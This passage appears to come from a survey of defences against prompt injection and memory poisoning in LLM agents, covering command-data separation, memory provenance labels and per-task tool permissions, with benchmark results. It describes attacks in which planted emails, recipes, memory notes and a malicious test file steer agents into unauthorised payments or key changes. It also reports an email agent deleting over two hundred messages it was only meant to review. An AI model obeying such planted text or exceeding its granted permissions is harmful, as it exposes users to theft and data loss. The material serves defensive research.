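| DRIFT | 11.4 | 7.1 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| PIPES | 2.3 | 1.1 | 92.5 | 86.5 |

PIPES did best on both measures, though its own developers ran the comparison and the attacker controlled only one piece of text at a time. PIPES combines reliable labels with the learned judgment of a screening model, which can still make mistakes. PIPES also doesn't check facts, so a lie passes if it is typical of its source and nothing more trusted contradicts it.

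Without a defence, attacks on Luna also succeeded far less often on AgentDyn, which includes the software projects (4 of 60 cases), than on VitaBench, which includes the restaurants (48 of 135). The two benchmarks differ in several ways, so the gap may have more than one cause. It would fit a model that has learned to reject instructions from strangers but still tends to accept their factual claims.

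### Guarantees and error rates

Bhattarai and Vu argue that no amount of training can guarantee that a model will never treat data as a command. Their theorem covers any system that puts trusted and untrusted text into a single stream and uses the content and the model's own computation to decide what counts as a command. They conclude that in such a system, some text will make the model treat data as a command "with non-zero probability". They reason that a learned classifier draws a boundary in the space of possible texts, and an attacker who can write any text can cross it. A second model that guards the first has the same weakness if it reads the same stream.

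The theorem is weaker than it sounds because a model that samples its output gives almost every continuation some probability, so a "non-zero" probability could be one in five or one in a trillion. The proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't show how hard an attacker would have to search. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system with authenticated labels. Kariyappa and colleagues cite designs that build the distinction between instructions and data into the model's internal representations. An attacker may be unable to forge such a label, but whether the model acts on it correctly still depends on training.

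Training alone therefore offers no guarantee. Bhattarai and Vu suggest getting that guarantee from a gate outside the model. The model may only propose actions from a fixed list, and ordinary software allows or denies each one according to a written policy. CaMeL, another design, sets the agent's steps before the agent reads any untrusted data.

A gate's effectiveness depends on its policy. One of Bhattarai and Vu's sample rules requires the user's confirmation before the agent reads confidential material if the agent's most recent input was untrusted. Suppose the agent reads a stranger's email, then the firm's own calendar, and then requests the payroll. The rule no longer applies because the most recent input is trusted, but the email may still be influencing the agent. A rule that counted every untrusted input since the task began would close this gap, but it would require many more confirmations.

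There is also a reasonable case for tolerating errors when little is at stake. If an agent only suggests recipes, a successful attack results in a bad suggestion, and most people would tolerate that, as they do a spam filter that misses some spam. But Bhattarai and Vu rightly point out that a 5% success rate for attacks is not reassuring when one success can leak credentials.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

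1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63% when p is 1%, and about 1% when p is 0.01%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it on everyone who runs the same model. Lowering p helps, but how low it needs to be depends on how many people will try and the worst harm a single success can do. The agent's designers can limit that harm by restricting its permissions.

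### Four uses of a message

The categories "instruction" and "data" are too coarse for many real messages. A message can inform an agent, instruct it, authorise an action or give feedback on past work, and a sender entitled to do one of these isn't necessarily entitled to do the others. The table applies these distinctions to the bookkeeping agent, under one plausible set of rules.

| Message | Informs | Instructs | Authorises | Serves as feedback |
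|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's request, through her login | Yes | Yes | Payments up to her own limit | Yes |
| The finance director's approval, in the payment system | Yes | No | The payment on the screen | No |
| A supplier's invoice | About what the supplier is charging | No | No | No |
| A supplier's email that reports the director's approval | Only that the supplier says so | No | No | No |
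| A customer's rating | About the customer's satisfaction | No | No | Only as the firm decides |

Informing an agent requires the least of a source, but the source must still be in a position to know, as the restaurant example shows. An instruction must come from a principal or someone a principal has authorized to give it. Permission may have to come from somebody else, such as a director who approves large payments but never tells the agent what to do. Feedback must come from a source entitled to judge the matter it addresses. The customers who rewarded the refund agent with high ratings were entitled to say they were pleased, but not to decide the firm's refund policy.

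### A recipe that names a payment card

A user tells a cooking agent to order the ingredients for a recipe on a website. The recipe contains an instruction to use the payment card ending in 9876, and the agent does so. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* counts this as a violation of source authorisation, because only the user should choose the card. But the user asked the agent to follow the recipe, and nobody would object if it obeyed the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F.

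The framework tries to allow for the oven with an exception. Its full formula accepts an unauthenticated source s if the action serves the user's objective:

s ∈ S or Hₐ = 1

Here Hₐ is 1 when the action serves the objective and 0 when it doesn't. According to the framework, paying with the named card serves the objective of buying ingredients, so Hₐ is 1 and the formula permits an action that the text calls a violation.

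The formula fails because it treats the purchase as a whole. A better rule would specify which source may supply each argument of the tool call. The recipe may supply the ingredients and quantities, while the card and the delivery address must come from the user. A harness can enforce this without knowing what influenced the model, by filling in the card from the user's settings and ignoring any card the model proposes. Because the recipe may set quantities, it could still call for far too much saffron, so the user would also want a spending limit.

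Information can be hard to distinguish from instructions. In a related example, the cooking agent buys a new pan because the recipe recommends a particular brand. The framework classifies this as the agent drifting from its task, because no outside source commanded the purchase. But it also defines an instruction as any input that caused an action, and the recommendation caused this one. A rule that the agent may buy only food matters more to the user than the classification, because it would have prevented the unwanted purchase.

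### A colleague's request

Suppose a colleague emails a bookkeeper to ask for last quarter's travel expenses, and the bookkeeper's agent reads the email first. Even though the request is legitimate, the email has no authority of its own under OpenAI's rules, because it reached the agent as the output of a tool. The agent can tell the bookkeeper about the request, and perhaps find the figures and draft a reply, but she decides whether to send it.

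If a user has told the agent in advance to answer routine requests from colleagues, a colleague's email can act as an instruction, but only within the limits of what she delegated. The harness also has to establish who sent the email, using the mail system's authentication instead of the name at the bottom. Even a genuine message may contain a paragraph that the colleague pasted from elsewhere without reading.

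Even a sincere request can make the agent a confused deputy, which uses its own permissions to do something the requester isn't allowed to do. This can happen with the employee who asked for everyone's salary, unless the harness fetches the figures with that employee's permissions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* mostly assumes one agent that serves one user, and leaves open how authority should work when several people share an agent.

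### Silence and habit

An agent tells a bookkeeper that it will pay an invoice at five o'clock unless she objects, but she is on a plane and doesn't reply. The agent can learn almost nothing from her silence, since it would be the same if she had agreed, disagreed or never seen the message. If she had earlier agreed that small payments to known suppliers go ahead unless she objects, the agent may make such a payment, but the permission comes from that earlier decision.

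OpenAI's rules for longer tasks are compatible with this view, although they don't discuss silence directly. The agent and user agree on a scope, which includes limits such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and when the agent must ask the user. Only explicit approval can widen the scope. Each scope also has a time limit, after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope, so permission eventually expires if the user says nothing.

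A click on "approve" is better evidence of approval than silence, and if the harness handles the click, an attacker's text can't forge it. But the click proves only that someone at the user's screen pressed a button. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions may teach them to confirm everything. A person who has approved many harmless requests may not read the next one.

The habit of approving requests without reading them is especially risky when the agent writes the terms. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the user asks for flights and a hotel without mentioning a price. The agent proposes a total budget of $4,000, along with dates and other details, and asks whether this is right. If the user agrees without reading, the agent has in effect set its own spending limit. A harness could reduce this risk by requiring the user to type the limit and by tying each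 approval to the exact action and amount on the screen.

Habitual approval is also poor feedback. If the bookkeeper has approved fifty small payments to familiar suppliers, an agent might learn that she approves payments in general. But those approvals are very weak evidence that she would approve a first payment to a new account, so the agent should ask about that one as if she had never approved anything.

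## How stored memories gain authority

A harness can record that a message came from a supplier rather than the bookkeeper, but the record helps only while it stays attached to the message. Agents that work over many sessions rarely keep everything they read. In a step called memory consolidation, a language model reads a stretch of conversation and writes short notes for later use. A note may repeat a statement without recording who made it.

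Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this failure authority collapse. For example, a user tells an agent that she lives in Seattle, and the agent notes, "The user lives in Seattle." Another user never says where she lives, but the agent reads a third party's report that she lives in Seattle and writes the same note. Only the first user has said anything that could authorise a change to her profile. In the next session, the agent cannot tell from either note whether the user supplied the information herself.

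The third party may well be right about Seattle, and the report contains no instruction, so an attack filter has nothing to detect. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a filter that caught 83% of prompt injections but blocked none of 360 false statements from entering an agent's memory.

### Three labels

Zhan and colleagues propose giving each memory a label that limits its uses:

- An authorised memory may support a fact about the user, a preference, a decision or an instruction.
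- An attested memory records what a trusted source asserted, but does not by itself show what the user wants.
- An unendorsed memory may serve as context, but the agent can't base a protected action on it, such as changing a profile, unless the user approves.

The labels don't rank memories by how likely they are to be true. A calendar is an excellent source for whether Tuesday at three is free, so that information can be attested. But it doesn't show whether the user wants to book that hour, which she may be keeping free on purpose. If an agent sees that the hour is free and notes "The user chose Tuesday at three", it has recorded an observation as a decision the user never made.

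The formal condition compares the uses a memory seems to allow with those its source allows. Let p be a claim in a history H, and let ℓ*(p, H) be the correct label for it. Π(ℓ) is the set of uses that a label ℓ permits, and Π̂(m) is the set of uses that the stored memory m implies. A false upgrade occurs when

Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ*(p, H))

In the Seattle example, the note without its label implies that the agent may update the profile, which the label "unendorsed" does not permit. Zhan and colleagues call it authority laundering when an attacker deliberately causes a memory to gain authority in this way.

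### Testing with matched histories

The researchers built their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, from 50 customer service conversations about airlines, shops and telecoms. They combined each conversation with seven kinds of upgrade, such as a third party's report becoming a fact about the user, or an assistant's suggestion becoming the user's decision. This gave 350 matched pairs of histories.

In one pair of conversations, a user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the first version, she adds that her home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, she doesn't mention it, but the tool's answer includes a third-party report that Asterhaven is her home. The conversations are otherwise the same. A later request depends on her home city without naming it, so the agent has to rely on its memory. The same tool call is correct after the first version but unauthorised after the second.

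Seven models wrote memories under seven sets of instructions. The researchers adapted five of these sets from memory products (Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta) and wrote the other two themselves. False upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one of the instruction sets adapted from Mem0, stored none of the 350 claims that the user hadn't made, so it had nothing to upgrade.

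Omissions were common everywhere. On average, the writers omitted 74.0% of the claims the user hadn't made, stored 17.8% with more authority than the source allowed, and stored 8.2% with the limits intact. About two-thirds of the stored claims therefore gained authority. GPT-5.5 added authority to the smallest share of claims, 5.2% on average, mainly because it stored so few. Gemini 3.1 Pro added authority to the largest share, 30.4%.

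### Asking the writer to keep the source

To separate forgetting from mislabelling, the researchers marked the important passage and told the writers to store it. The writers then stored far more of the claims, and upgrades rose from 21.6% of the claims under neutral instructions to 55.8%. When the researchers also asked the writers to preserve who had said what, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, upgrades fell to 9.9%, and the writers stored almost as many claims as before.

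Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the models. Their figures also support a more hopeful reading, since five of the seven models had upgrade rates below 10% when asked to keep the source, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell to 0.6%. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was still 29.7%. The rates would probably be somewhat higher in ordinary use, where nobody marks the sentence that will matter later.

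### Acting on a memory

In a second experiment, an agent received the memory directly and then handled the later request. The table shows averages over seven models, as percentages.

| What the agent saw | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim without its source | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| The claim without its source, and a general warning about memory | 26.2 | 26.1 |
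| The claim without its source, and the correct label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The claim with its source in words, and the correct label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

The two figures in the first row had to be about equal because, without the source, an agent's input was identical in both versions of a pair. The agent could not tell when acting was wrong, so the 50.3% measures how readily agents act on a memory of unknown origin. It doesn't estimate how often they exceed their authority in practice.

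The second row is more worrying, because those agents could read that the claim came from a third party and still acted on it in 40.5% of cases. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found something similar in a test where agents controlled access to files. A false note that Alice was an administrator misled four of five models about equally often whether the claim was written as fact or attributed to a user. With the word "probably" in the note, all five granted far fewer requests. Models seem to respond more to how confident a note sounds than to its source.

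Keeping the whole conversation doesn't solve the problem either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested how models handled arrangements that an assistant had proposed, such as turning down all cold sales pitches. In each pair of conversations, the user accepted the proposal in one and ignored it in the other. Given the full history, four models both acted after acceptance and asked first after silence in at most 14% of pairs.

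An explicit label worked much better than either. But GPT-5.4 mini still took the unauthorised action in 33.1% of cases when it had the correct label but no wording that stated the source.

### Adding labels automatically

The researchers, who knew the right answers, supplied the labels in that experiment. In an end-to-end test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them, while Qwen3.7-Max identified the message that best supported each memory. Ordinary software turned that message's role into a label and stored it with the memory.

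The agent took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 of the 350 authorised tasks without labels and 140 with them, so task success stayed at about 40%.

This is a good result, but the 350 pairs come from only 50 conversations, and the researchers' 95% interval for the rate with labels runs from zero to 7.1%. They also used some of the pairs to choose the models. On the 70 pairs they held back, unauthorised actions fell from ten to none, but those pairs come from only ten conversations, so the same method gives an upper limit of about 28%.

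Low task success also limits what the test can show. The writer stored the needed claim in only 256 of the 350 authorised histories, and the agent then used it correctly about 54% of the time. A label couldn't help in the other 94 histories, because the claim wasn't in memory. A better agent would store more and act more often, which would give it more chances to go wrong.

Each history was made by inserting the decisive sentence into an otherwise ordinary conversation, and no attacker adapted to the labels. An attacker might try to mislead the model that decides which message a memory came from. That decision is a learned judgement, so it does not provide the unforgeable source that command–data separation requires.

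The benchmark also uses a very simple policy to assign labels. It treats everything the user says as authorised, everything the assistant says as attested and every tool result as unendorsed. The calendar result therefore gets the same label as a stranger's web page, although the researchers' own definition would permit a higher one. In a firm, a director's approval may reach the agent through a payment system, which is a tool. That approval should count for more than an email that the bookkeeper pastes into the chat, but this policy ranks it lower. Zhan and colleagues expect each deployment to set its own policy, but they tested only this one.

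### Claims with several sources

Many useful memories combine sources. Suppose a bookkeeper tells her agent to pay a supplier every month, the supplier's email gives an account number, and the agent notes that it should pay that account monthly. Labeling the note as the bookkeeper's gives the account number her authority, while labeling it as the supplier's takes that authority away from her instruction.

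The cautious solution is to give every memory the lowest label of any source in the conversation. When Zhan and colleagues tried this, unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did completed tasks. Nearly every conversation includes some tool output, so nearly every memory was unusable.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, limit the damage by tracking each claim separately. If supp(q) is the set of observations that support a claim q in memory m, their rule is

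auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) }

A claim can have no more authority than its weakest supporting source, unless the user confirms it for a particular purpose. The harness keeps the record of sources and ignores any statement in a note about the note's own origin. It then checks the arguments of each tool call, and allows a payment only if it is based on a claim the user has confirmed. The agent in the example could remember the monthly payment and the account number, but it would have to ask the user about the account before paying.

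No unauthorised high-risk action passed this check in the tests. The rule almost guarantees this result if the recorded sources are correct, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies the rule. Identifying which observations support a claim is harder once a model has paraphrased them. The system matches concrete details such as account numbers and web addresses, and when several sources match, it uses the least trusted one.

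Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes that an agent may also act on an outside claim if two independent trusted sources support it, such as a company register and the bank, so that it asks the user less often. Two copies of the same web page would not count as independent sources.

### Showing labels or enforcing them

AuthMem-Bench showed labels to the agent and relied on it to obey them, whereas Xu and colleagues had the harness enforce them. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared the two approaches on an invented office assistant that worked through 60 sessions. Some of the documents it read contained false details, such as a new payout account, or instructions to send material to an outside address. The table shows the percentage of these planted items that later caused a wrong action.

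| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Showing the label was nearly enough for four of the models. A firm can't be sure its next model will behave like those four, which is a good reason to enforce labels anyway. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often against labels that the harness shows but doesn't enforce.

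Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement lowered the share of requests that each model completed correctly without involving the user to 86%, from between 89% and 100%. The agent or the harness had to check each outside fact with the user once, and the harness then stored it as the user's own statement. The number of checks therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent needs, not on how often it uses them.

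Labels without enforcement hindered the more careful models more. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% of requests without involving the user. During consolidation, the harness merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject and gave the result the lower of their two trust labels, so the agent asked again. More than half of its exchanges with the user concerned a detail she had already supplied. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted notes.

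### Permissions that change

A memory from a reliable source can still be out of date. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) describe a February 2026 case in which an owner told an email agent to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when its software condensed the conversation, and it deleted more than two hundred messages it was only supposed to review.

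Their own experiments concern permissions that people grant, narrow and withdraw over time. In one example, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, until a later message restricts this to lunches. An accounting record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the model writing the memory notes adds refreshments to the permission. When such models updated structured notes without seeing earlier messages again, their notes permitted up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. A second model given notes with these errors acted on the mistaken permissions in 99.0% of trials, but in only 1 of 390 after the researchers corrected the notes.

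Checking sources helped less here than in AuthMem-Bench. A filter that kept only permissions from people entitled to grant them cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. It deleted valid permissions whose records also cited a colleague, and kept records that listed the right person but the wrong scope.

Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every third batch of messages worked better. On average, unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3%, and legitimate ones rose slightly. But the timing of the rebuild matters a great deal. In a small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

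## Granting and enforcing access to tools

A harness enforces trust labels on memories by inspecting the agent's tool calls, and some calls are much easier to inspect than others. A payment tool might take a supplier number and an amount, which software can compare with a list of approved suppliers and a spending limit. A command line takes a piece of text that could copy a customer list, install a program or delete a project, so few simple rules can limit what it does.

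### Bounded and unbounded tools

*Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces* (Pelov, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress for engineers who write internet standards. It uses "capability" to mean a tool, not an unforgeable grant, and divides the tools that agents call into two classes, bounded and dynamic. A bounded tool has a complete, machine-readable description of its inputs, outputs and errors, so software can check a call against it without using a language model. A dynamic tool, such as one that answers questions in ordinary language, is deliberately open-ended.

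Pelov argues that many tools could be bounded, because they wrap database queries and web services that already had exact interfaces. But the Model Context Protocol gives a provider no way to declare that a tool is bounded, so a cautious policy has to treat every tool as open-ended. No independent party confirms that a tool behaves as its provider describes. The description can change after somebody has approved it, and it has no version number that would tie the approval to a particular version. Tools return errors to the model as free text, which an attacker may be able to influence.

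A tool can have a precise interface and still have broad effects. A command line, for example, can be described exactly as taking one string and returning another, but checking that a command is a string reveals almost nothing about what it will do. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev call command execution the broadest kind of effect a coding agent can have. An unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets and install packages with the user's privileges. The effects of a code interpreter are just as hard to limit.

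Designers can replace a command line with several narrow tools, restrict which commands it accepts, or run it in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. Coding agents often need both command restrictions and a sandbox, because few developers could list in advance every command a repair might require.

### Hiding, forbidding and listing

The simplest restriction is a sentence in the prompt that forbids an action. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with enforcement by testing GPT-5.4-mini with the same policy, either written as text or enforced by software checks before each tool call. The test had 100 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones.

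| | Attacks succeeded (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 22 | 86 |
| Policy in the prompt | 17 | 86 |
| Policy enforced by software | 4 | 75 |

The written policy did little to stop the attacks, though it blocked no legitimate work. Enforcement stopped most of the attacks but also some legitimate work. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorisation decisions, supports using software to enforce the refusals that a program can check and relying on training to reduce the model's failures on authorised requests.

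A harness can also hide a tool from the model. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) found that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, offered at least 15 tools in every session, although summarising a document used only one. The paper's system, AgentWarden, learns which tools each of six types of task needs. It lists only those tools in the agent's instructions and blocks the rest in the agent's configuration. Blocking matters because a model could guess the name of a common, unlisted tool.

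AgentWarden blocked every attempt to run a shell command in a test of 500 tasks, but on the AgentDojo benchmark it reduced successful attacks only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach say this is because the AgentDojo attacks put malicious text in the results of tool calls, while AgentWarden governs only the calls themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because the system in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also governs only tool calls, and it reduced successful attacks on the same benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, though with a different model.

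A likelier reason is that Progent checks the arguments of a tool call, such as the address an email is sent to. A bookkeeping agent that sends payment reminders needs an email tool, and an attacker could use the same tool to write to a different address. Hiding the tool would stop the attacker's email, but it would also stop the reminders. Shi and colleagues also tested a defence in which a model chose whole tools for each task and removed the others. With this defence, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks than with Progent's argument rules. By default, many developers can control access only to whole tools. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the agent frameworks in its audit could limit which tools a model had, but none authorised each call unless the developer added that check.

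Rules about arguments can be written as a deny list, which names what the agent may not do, or an allow list, which names what it may do and blocks everything else. A deny list for a coding agent typically covers password files and commands that erase a disk, but it can't cover an ordinary edit that happens to be malicious. An allow list can exclude such an edit if the task doesn't need it, but somebody has to know what the task needs. A per-task grant is an allow list that is discarded when the task ends, and a harness can divide it among several agents.

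### How CapScope grants permissions

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which adds divided per-task grants to Pi, an open-source coding agent. In their set-up, an orchestrator receives the user's request and delegates the work to three sub-agents. A runner runs the failing tests, a patcher edits the code, and a verifier runs the tests again.

CapScope defines a capability as a pair, Cap[e, φ]. The effect type, e, is Read, Write or Exec (running a command). The condition, φ, takes the arguments of a tool call and returns true or false. A capability covers a call if the tool has the effect type e and φ returns true for the arguments. For example, a Write capability for the folder src lets an agent edit src/parser.py but not the README.

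CapScope resolves each path to its real location before checking it, so an agent can't use ".." or a link to reach files outside a permitted folder. It also splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run pytest, a program that runs Python tests, doesn't extend to a second command added on the same line.

The harness keeps a separate store of capabilities for each agent, where the model can't read or change it. Hardy's capabilities worked differently, because a program held them itself and used them to identify a file. In CapScope the model still names a file, and the harness looks up whether that agent may use it. Three rules govern the stores:

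- **Mint** creates permissions. A separate model call sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the whole task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and turns it into a fixed ceiling, D, before any agent reads the contents of a file.
- **Derive** passes permissions on. An agent that delegates a subtask requests capabilities for the sub-agent, and the harness installs only those that fall within the delegating agent's ceiling. Cap[e, φ′] falls within Cap[e, φ] if φ′(a) implies φ(a) for all arguments a.
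- **Invoke** uses permissions. The harness runs a tool call only if a capability in the calling agent's own store covers it. Otherwise the model receives a refusal.

The orchestrator can delegate permissions up to D, even if its own store is smaller or read-only. A sub-agent can delegate no more than its own store allows. Further delegation can therefore narrow access from the folder src to one file in it, but can't widen it again.

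### Why later text cannot widen the grant

From these rules it follows that nothing an agent reads during the task can cause a call outside D:

1. The harness fixes D before any agent reads a file's contents or a command's output, so that text can't have influenced D.
2. The orchestrator's own store falls within D.
3. Each sub-agent's store falls within the ceiling of the agent that created it. That ceiling is either D or a store that already falls within D, so every sub-agent's store falls within D, however long the chain of delegation.
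4. The harness runs a call only if the caller's store covers it. By steps 2 and 3, D covers it too.
5. Text that an agent reads later can change what the model requests. It can't change D, the stores or the check, because the harness keeps all of them outside the model.

The argument assumes that every effect passes through the harness and that the conditions are coded correctly. It also assumes that nobody approves extra permissions during the task, since CapScope treats such an approval as a new mint. The first step also has a small gap, because the model that predicts the ceiling reads file names, and an attacker who can add a file to the project can choose its name. Bouras and colleagues did not evaluate attacks through file names.

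The proof covers only calls outside D. Malicious text can still influence which part of D a sub-agent receives or cause an agent to misuse a permission it has.

### The test runner and the poisoned message

In CapScope's main example, a developer asks the orchestrator to fix failing tests in a program's login code. The ceiling allows the agents to read the project, write in the src folder, and run pytest and a type checker. The orchestrator gives the runner permission only to read the tests folder and run pytest.

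An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking message when it runs. According to the message, a signing key has changed, and the tests will pass once someone puts the new key in src/auth/keys.py. The attacker chose this key and could use it to forge login tokens. The runner reads the message and tries to edit keys.py.

A deny list would allow the runner's edit, because the target is an ordinary source file. An allow list shared by all the agents would also allow it, because the patcher has to write in src to repair the program. CapScope blocks it because the runner's store contains no Write capability.

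The runner can still report the message to the orchestrator, which might pass it on to the patcher as a legitimate fix, and the patcher could then make the edit. In Miller's terms, the runner has no permission to edit the source but may still have some authority to do so. The planted test file is also a program, so when pytest runs it, it could write the new key itself without misleading any model. Only a sandbox around pytest would prevent that. The example is therefore more convincing for an attacker who controls text, such as a README, than for one whose code the agent runs.

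### Results of the CapScope test

Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed a malicious instruction in a README, an AGENTS file, a skill file, a comment in the source code or the output of the tests. The instruction was to do something plausible but unnecessary, such as running a utility in the project, and they checked the disk afterwards for the effects of that action. They ran every combination of project and location three times under each of four sets of rules, for 300 runs in total.

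| Rules | Injected action carried out (of 75) | Repairs completed (of 75) | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 | 72 | 145 |
| One deny list for all tasks | 46 | 70 | 140 |
| One allow list per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 |

The deny list made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary ones that weren't on it. Limiting permissions to the task helped somewhat, and the improvement was much larger with CapScope, which divides permissions among the agents. CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared allow list but took longer.

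Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness let it through in only three. All three attacks came from the AGENTS file, which the orchestrator normally reads before it decides what each sub-agent may do. Bouras and colleagues say such an attack can succeed if a grant is wider than the subtask needs, or if the injected text influences which permissions the orchestrator requests for a sub-agent.

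Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the predicted ceiling left out a necessary permission. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit, but no agent passed it to the patcher. In the last three, the tests eventually passed, but the session ran out of time. The model caused part of the delay by repeating requests that the harness had already refused, which it did in 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack.

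The test was small. All the agents ran on one model, Qwen3.5-flash, and fixing the bugs was much simpler than a large maintenance task, where a prediction is more likely to miss something. The researchers also used the same attack text everywhere they placed it and did not rewrite it to exploit CapScope's rules.

### What CapScope does not cover

CapScope doesn't keep data secret. Its Read capabilities apply to the dedicated file-reading tool, but any agent allowed to run commands can also use search and listing programs, which can inspect files outside the agent's permitted folders. An agent can also copy a secret it is allowed to read into a file it is allowed to write. Preventing this copying requires limits on where data may flow.

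An agent can also misuse a permission it was granted. If the patcher itself reads a malicious comment in the source code, it already has the Write capability needed to follow the comment's instructions. CapScope might restrict the patcher's writes to one folder or file, but it can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one within the files it allows.

CapScope's command check covers only what the agent types, so it wouldn't stop the planted test file from changing source code when pytest runs that file. CapScope also removes output redirections before it compares a command with the allowed ones, which means an agent without a Write capability might redirect an allowed command's output into a source file. Bouras and colleagues leave both problems to a sandbox around the process.

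### Who writes the policy

CapScope relies on a model's prediction, frozen before the work begins. Progent also uses a model, which writes a policy from the user's request, but the policy can change during the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. The model therefore proposes adding the tools for reading emails and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that recipient.

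Progent compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. A logic solver makes the comparison, so an attacker who misleads the model that writes the policy still can't expand the policy without approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected that updates in an earlier version of Progent depended on a model to filter out malicious instructions. Using a solver answers part of that objection.

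Progent's headline reduction from 39.9% to 1.0% doesn't test this guarantee, however, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user. The protection then depends on the model writing good policies. When they kept the initial policy fixed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so most of the benefit came from the policy the model wrote before it had read anything untrusted. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, which suggests that asking for approval wouldn't interrupt the user often in tasks like these.

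The system in *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes its permissions from the services that an agent uses. Gmail, for example, already groups its operations into scopes, such as one that allows reading and another that also allows deletion. The agent submits a plan of its tool calls, and a solver looks for the set of scopes that minimises

Σ cost(v) · x_v

where x_v is 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 otherwise, and every planned call must be covered. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. The user then approves the result once, for the session or permanently.

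MiniScope doesn't rely on a model to decide how much access to grant, although a misled agent can still submit a bad plan, which the user has to notice. The method also works on existing products. Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when its advertised actions needed only 32. Those scopes allowed it to modify and delete emails, although the product only offered to read them. But MiniScope can't restrict access more precisely than the service's own scopes do. If a scope allows an agent to send email, an attacker can still choose the recipient.

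AIRGuard, which enforced the policy in the GPT-5.4-mini comparison, decides whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it. Each grant records who issued it, which agent it is for, which targets and actions it covers, and when it expires. The issuer must be a trusted source, so a web page can't grant anything. Permissions for a single step can be narrower than those for the task, but never wider. AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions, and can block an action that the grant covers if the estimate is high, but it can't permit an action outside the grant, however low the estimate.

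This estimate seems to be AIRGuard's weak point. Qin and colleagues found that in 11 of the 17 attacks that succeeded against two GPT models on one benchmark, the guard had failed to recognise the decisive action as dangerous. The guard can also be too strict. In one case it refused to let an agent read a list of vendors, then allowed it to read seven other purchasing documents.

| System | Who writes the policy | When it is fixed | When a grant ends |
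|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | A model, from the request and file names; code validates it | Before the agents read any file | With the session |
| Progent | A model, from the request and later from tool results | Narrows at any time; widens only with approval | With the task, or earlier if an update removes it |
| MiniScope | A solver, from the service's scopes and the agent's plan; the user approves | When the agent submits a plan | After one use, with the session, or when the user revokes it |
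| AIRGuard | The user's task and trusted policy, narrowed for each step | At each action, within the task's grant | After a number of steps, at a deadline or with the task |

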